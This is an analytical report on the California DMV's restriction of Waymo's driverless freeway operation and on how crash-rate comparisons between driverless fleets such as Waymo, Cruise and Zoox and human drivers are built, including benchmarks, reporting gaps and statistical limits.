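The restriction stays in place until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timetable, and neither Potter nor KQED mentions a numerical standard. By early December, Waymo had not announced a return.

The restriction also makes the evidence harder to collect. It covers driverless testing as well as public rides, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026), although Waymo may still test with a specialist in the car. The fleet had 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days to 9 November. If the test cars drove 5 per cent as many freeway miles as the fleet did, they would have an incident about once every 73 days at the old rate, so a month without one would be weak evidence of improvement. They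 would need about seven months without an incident to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate had fallen.

Even that treats the incidents as independent, and a specialist will usually take over before the car goes in.

Waymo can get evidence faster by seeking out real closures or staging its own. It could run hundreds of approaches in a week, with cones missing, signs knocked over or a truck hiding the arrow board. But the June software had presumably passed similar tests.

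Driverless cars could sensibly return to freeways in steps, starting at hours when few crews are working. Waymo and the DMV would agree beforehand on a limit on incidents. The DMV would then rely partly on the cars' performance in service.

### Do eight recalls mean that the tests are weak?

The two November filings brought Waymo's total to eight recalls in less than three years. This could mean that oversight works, because the company finds faults, reports them and corrects every car, often before anyone is hurt. In June, Waymo defended itself by saying it had restricted its cars, informed regulators and recalled the cars voluntarily. But so many recalls could also mean that Waymo's release tests aren't good enough.

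The number of recalls alone can't settle this, because it grows with the fleet. Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, covered 444 cars, about a tenth of the November figure. A fault that appears once in 5 million miles takes two and a half weeks to show up in a fleet driving 2 million miles a week, and almost six months in a fleet a tenth the size. A growing operator will therefore find more faults even while its software improves. A company that files recalls readily will also look worse than one that calls its repairs routine, so a regulator that treated every recall as a disgrace would encourage companies not to file.

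The freeway incidents are much stronger evidence of weak tests, because the same hazard recurred after the April measures and again after the June software. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody was hurt on Highway 101. But engineers knew which hazard the June release had to deal with, and their tests still didn't predict how it would perform, which is harder to excuse than if the hazard had been unfamiliar.

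Waymo's response also seems to have been slower in the autumn. In April and May, its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving within a day of clusters of incidents. Rivers, Potter and KQED mention no such restriction between the start of October and the DMV's order. If Waymo imposed none, the DMV did what the company's own committee had done in the spring.

### One kind of road or the whole fleet

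Restricting the ODD makes sense when the danger is confined to conditions that an operator can easily avoid. Waymo can use its map to keep its cars off freeways without new perception software, while still carrying passengers and collecting data on city streets. This fault would also do the most damage on freeways, because a car at 65 mph has almost seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 mph, and the workers are on foot.

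However, the same fault may also occur on city streets, which have cones, closed lanes and officers directing traffic. Waymo's recall over manual traffic control concerned junctions. The restriction makes a misread closure less deadly, but not less likely. It also moves trips onto streets with more crossings, cyclists and pedestrians, so some of the risk the DMV removed from road workers will fall on other people. How much depends on the cars' crash rates on each kind of road.

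Reducing the number of cars is a cruder measure. In August 2023, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night. The cut gave the DMV time and should have roughly halved the number of crashes, but it didn't change the software, so each mile driven was as dangerous as before. The pedestrian crash happened about six weeks later.

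Stopping the whole fleet is justified when the fault could appear on any street, when nobody yet knows its cause, or when the authority can't trust the operator. The first two conditions applied to Cruise on the day after the crash. The DMV can limit a restriction on Waymo to freeways only if it believes that Waymo is reporting what its cars do everywhere else. In October 2023, the DMV had just learned that it could not rely on Cruise for such reports.

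## What the crash record of driverless fleets shows

California's DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in a year when they were building a very good crash record on city streets. The ban is consistent with that record because the DMV acted on one hazard, while a crash record averages everything the fleet did.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to estimated rates for human drivers on the same kinds of street in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. These are the results for its 271.3 million driverless miles, with rates per million miles:

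| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 79–85% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 77–85% |
| Airbag fired in the Waymo car | 13 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer | 92–98% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 85–99% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages and totals, and the intervals from those counts, assuming the human rate is known exactly. The intervals account only for chance, so an error in the human rate would shift each whole interval.

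The last row is based on the least data. Human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had three. Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" when it can't get a report in time. If three unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would drop from 95 to 90 per cent.

The reduction in injury crashes varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. But they had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of only 48 per cent. These 88 crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

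An earlier peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), found much the same pattern over 56.7 million miles through January 2025. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, with an interval of 87 to 99 per cent, and no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types.

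### How researchers build a human benchmark

Waymo calculates a crash rate for human drivers from the crashes that police recorded in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It divides the number of crashes by the miles people drove in those vehicles on those roads. Because crash rates also vary within a county, it weights each area by how much its own cars drive there.

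Waymo's crash reports also include milder collisions than police records of human drivers do. Waymo must report even very light contact to NHTSA, and in 41 per cent of its reported collisions (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists) neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Few people would call the police about such a collision. Comparing only crashes with injuries or airbag deployments avoids most of this mismatch.

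NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32 per cent of injury crashes to police, so 100 recorded crashes imply about 147 actual ones. Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers accordingly, but makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries. The airbag result is therefore a useful check on the injury result, and it shows the same 82 per cent reduction.

The analyst also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two of the drivers being measured. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Per million miles driven, that is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles has a rate 24 per cent lower than that of human drivers, but the rate would appear 32 per cent higher if the analyst mistakenly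 compared it with the 1.9 figure.

### How far one choice moves the result

The table below starts from Waymo's injury figure and changes the method.

| Method | Injury reduction |
|---|---|
| As Waymo calculates it | 82% |
| Assume that empty cars injure people as often as occupied ones | 75% |
| No correction for unreported human crashes | 74% |
| Count human crashes, not crashed vehicles (a mistake) | 68% |
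| Divide Waymo's crashes by passenger-carrying miles only, if half the miles are empty | 64% |
| No correction, and the mistake as well | 53% |

None of these changes removes the advantage. The last row includes a plain error and still leaves Waymo with about half the human rate.

The choice of area can matter more than any of them. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 before correcting for unreported crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) calculated 1.27 for the San Francisco urbanised area, which also includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not yet drive. With the IIHS benchmark, corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 64 per cent instead of 90. The IIHS benchmark probably understates the human crash rate where Waymo drives, since dense streets have more crashes, but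 a gap this large needs an explanation, and neither analysis gives one.

When a fleet has driven few miles, a single crash can change the result noticeably. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) examines Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. One version of its abstract gives an 80 per cent reduction in injury crashes, corresponding to four crashes, while the version on Waymo's website gives 85 per cent, corresponding to three.

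### A count by outside researchers

The best check on Waymo's own work is *Rise of the machines*, by three IIHS researchers (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They started with crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. After merging duplicates, they had 977 incidents and read the written account of each one. About a quarter did not count, because the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or the event wasn't really a crash.

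For each of the remaining 736 incidents, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. The answer was yes or maybe for 22 per cent. This approach avoids estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report, but it depends on the researchers' judgement, as they acknowledge.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is a rate 68 per cent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent. The reduction in injury crashes was 81 per cent, close to Waymo's own figure.

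The judgement about reporting greatly affects the result. Waymo's crash rate is 88 per cent below the human rate if only the 25 definite cases count, but 83 per cent above it if all 372 of its driverless crashes on public roads count. The second comparison is unfair because it compares every crash Waymo reported, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to the police, but anyone who divides the raw federal count by the mileage will get a similar figure.

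The data on human drivers also contain errors. In Phoenix, the federal estimate of miles driven fell by almost a fifth between 2023 and 2024 while the number of crashes hardly changed, so the human crash rate appeared to rise from 4.56 to 5.55. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting, and found that the discrepancy made little difference to their conclusions.

Results for single cities ranged from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 3 per cent more in Austin. The Austin result was based on two crashes in about half a million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

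Teoh and colleagues also looked at which vehicle struck the other in rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead in two of the 64 crashes, and another driver hit them from behind in 13. Waymo's rate of hitting the vehicle ahead was 91 per cent below the human rate. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40 per cent lower, but the uncertainty interval for that figure just includes no difference.

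Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort the crash reports, making it practical to include every company that files them. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, with an interval of 5 to 23. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. A fleet that often braked for no reason would also be hit more, which would lower the ratio without making the fleet safer. Jang looked for signs of this and didn't find any, but the test was indirect.

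### Insurance claims

Insurance claims offer a different measure of harm. Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, compared third-party liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. A liability claim is a demand for compensation from someone who says the insured driver was responsible. These studies therefore reflect blame more closely than a count of all crashes does, although some claims fail.

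Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. A later study covered 25.3 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the later study also used a tougher benchmark, people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance. Compared with those drivers, Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

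That comparison is evidence against the suspicion that Waymo has a better crash record mainly because its cars are newer. But the larger study covers only 25.3 million miles, less than a tenth of the current total, and Waymo staff helped write both studies.

### Company authors and chosen roads

Seven Waymo employees wrote the 2023 paper. Even if every number is correct, a company that assesses itself can choose which outcomes to report, which benchmark to use and when to publish. Waymo replies that journals have peer-reviewed its methods, and that anyone can repeat the calculation by downloading its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) also explains changes in method and links to older versions of the data, so outsiders can see when a result has changed.

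The IIHS study is a stronger reply, because its researchers sorted the crashes themselves and chose a different benchmark. However, two of them had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies, and they had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. If Waymo had driven a fifth fewer miles than it reports, the reduction would be 60 per cent instead of 68. There is no sign that Waymo overstated its mileage, but an official record would remove the doubt.

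Another criticism is that Waymo drives where driving is easy. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) pointed out that its cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo partly corrects for this in its benchmark by leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The match is still imperfect, partly because Waymo has no figures for human mileage by time of day and so can't adjust for the higher crash rates late at night. The IIHS comparison is even less closely matched. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in that study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes, so the two groups probably drove on rather different streets.

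Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways, and no adjustment can extend the result to them. It also doesn't cover driving in snow, because the five areas studied get hardly any.

Another problem is that many driverless cars are empty when they crash. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody aboard. Jang found that occupancy explained about 42 per cent of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often someone was hurt. That figure is per crash, so it doesn't mean that occupancy explains 42 per cent of the reduction in injuries per mile. In the IIHS data, 15 of the 33 crashes with someone aboard involved a possible injury, compared with 6 of the 31 with an empty car. If the empty cars had matched the occupied ones, about 29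 crashes would have involved a possible injury instead of 21. Raising Waymo's present injury rate by a similar proportion gives the 75 per cent in the table above.

Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes show about the same reduction as injury crashes. This is a good argument that empty cars don't explain the reduction. Having nobody in the car to injure is also a real benefit, unless the car is making a trip that nobody would otherwise have made.

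The average human crash rate includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo defends using this average because its cars share the road with these drivers and because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. But a car can beat that average and still make mistakes that a careful driver would not. Teoh and colleagues say that a crash rate lower than that of human drivers does not make a fleet "safe".

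### What the mileage can settle

The evidence is now very strong that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury and airbag crashes per mile than the average human driver on surface streets in these five areas. Different researchers, using different benchmarks and kinds of records, have all found large reductions.

More miles have also settled some questions that were open in the IIHS data. Teoh and colleagues had only three Waymo crashes with cyclists. They estimated a rate 19 per cent above the human rate, with an interval from 62 per cent below to 269 per cent above. Waymo's larger record shows 86 per cent fewer injury crashes with cyclists than for human drivers, a statistically significant difference. The comparison is still uncertain for head-on crashes in which an airbag fired, with 9 for Waymo against 13 for human drivers.

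The most important open question is still whether driverless cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is higher than the death rate in the RAND calculation partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo could show a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence only if its cars had been in no more than one.

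A fleet half as deadly as human drivers would have only a 20 per cent chance of a record that good, and one 80 per cent less deadly would still miss it about a third of the time. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths. It reports three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless others are still marked "unknown".

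A car with far fewer serious crashes will probably also kill fewer people. But this is an inference, and it could be wrong if the remaining crashes are unusually deadly.

### One average, many releases

Waymo's 82 per cent figure combines every software release since the company began driving without anyone at the wheel. Waymo argues that splitting the miles into small groups would make each result less certain, and that recent miles already make up most of the total. Researchers also pool different manufacturers' systems when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling is fine for measuring what the technology has done so far, but it is a poor way to judge the software in the cars today.

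Subtracting Waymo's totals through December 2025 from those through June 2026 gives a rough idea of its recent performance. The earlier figures correspond to about 119 injury crashes in 170.7 million miles, which leaves about 64 in the next 100 million. Human drivers would have had around 360 over that distance. The reduction for the first half of 2026 is therefore also about 82 per cent, with no sign of a general decline in performance masked by earlier results. By the same method, Waymo had no new crashes with serious injuries in those six months, when human drivers would have had about 20. However, the newest crashes are also the most likely to be awaiting a police report.

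A half-year still covers several releases. In March 2026, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so a release in service for six weeks would cover about 24 million. At the average rate, it would have 16 injury crashes. A release that was 50 per cent more dangerous would have 24, which would raise Waymo's total from 183 to 191 and lower the published reduction from 82 to 81 per cent. A statistical test of that release alone, with a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm, would detect the change only about half the time, and only after the six weeks were over. The test would be of almost no use for serious injuries, because an average release would probably have none.

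A single hazard can be even harder to see in the average. Suppose a car meets some unusual situation once in 100,000 miles and handles it dangerously one time in ten, and one in 20 of those mistakes injures someone. This adds one injury crash per 20 million miles, which would again move the reduction only from 82 to 81 per cent, even though a 10 per cent failure rate is a serious danger to people in the car's path.

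The school bus and freeway failures did not raise Waymo's injury rate, because the cars hit nobody. Some safety advocates called Waymo's data incomplete when Hawkins reported the results in The Verge in March, and they are right about hazards of this kind.

Waymo's average injury reduction also combines different results across cities, including 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles. The company reports results only for cities where it has driven enough miles. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta in June. Most of the cities where it now operates are therefore missing from the comparison, and the results there could be better or worse.

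### Cruise, Zoox, Tesla and Baidu

No other company can be compared with human drivers as thoroughly as Waymo. Teoh and colleagues say other operators release little or no mileage data, and federal rules don't require them to publish it. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 89 for Waymo between 2021 and 2024, in supervised and driverless operation combined. Zoox's crash rate would match the human average if its cars drove about 2.5 million miles in that time, and would be better than average if they drove more.

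Waymo's record doesn't show how safe another company's driverless cars are. Cruise had 41 crashes while driverless, and its 2023 recall report put its mileage at a little over 5 million. That is roughly eight crashes per million miles, twice the human average in the IIHS study and six times Waymo's rate. The periods may not match exactly, and most of Cruise's crashes were in San Francisco, so the true gap could be smaller. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, also found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo in that city, based on about a million miles or less for each company.

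Types of crash can be compared without mileage data. When Jang left out the operator with the most crashes, the remaining driverless cars still rear-ended others only 14 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. The interval ran from 0 to 45, so these cars probably share this strength, but its size is uncertain. The ratio doesn't measure how often a company's cars crash, because a fleet could have twice as many crashes of every kind and keep the same ratio.

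Even this comparison can go wrong because companies fill in the reporting form differently. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only "none" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined, and might mistake the result for a finding about the whole industry.

Tesla has long published crash rates for its driver assistance, but a person supervises that system, so the figures don't measure the safety of a driverless taxi. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) explains that researchers have had to rely on rates that manufacturers choose to release, because police records don't show whether such a system was on. National averages are also a poor benchmark for these rates, since the roads and the age of the cars differ. To judge Tesla's driverless cars as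 IIHS judged Waymo's, researchers would need to know how many miles the cars drove unsupervised in each city.

The American reporting order does not cover Baidu's driving in China. Comparing Baidu's safety record with that of human drivers would require its total mileage, a count of crashes over those miles, and a human benchmark for the same streets.
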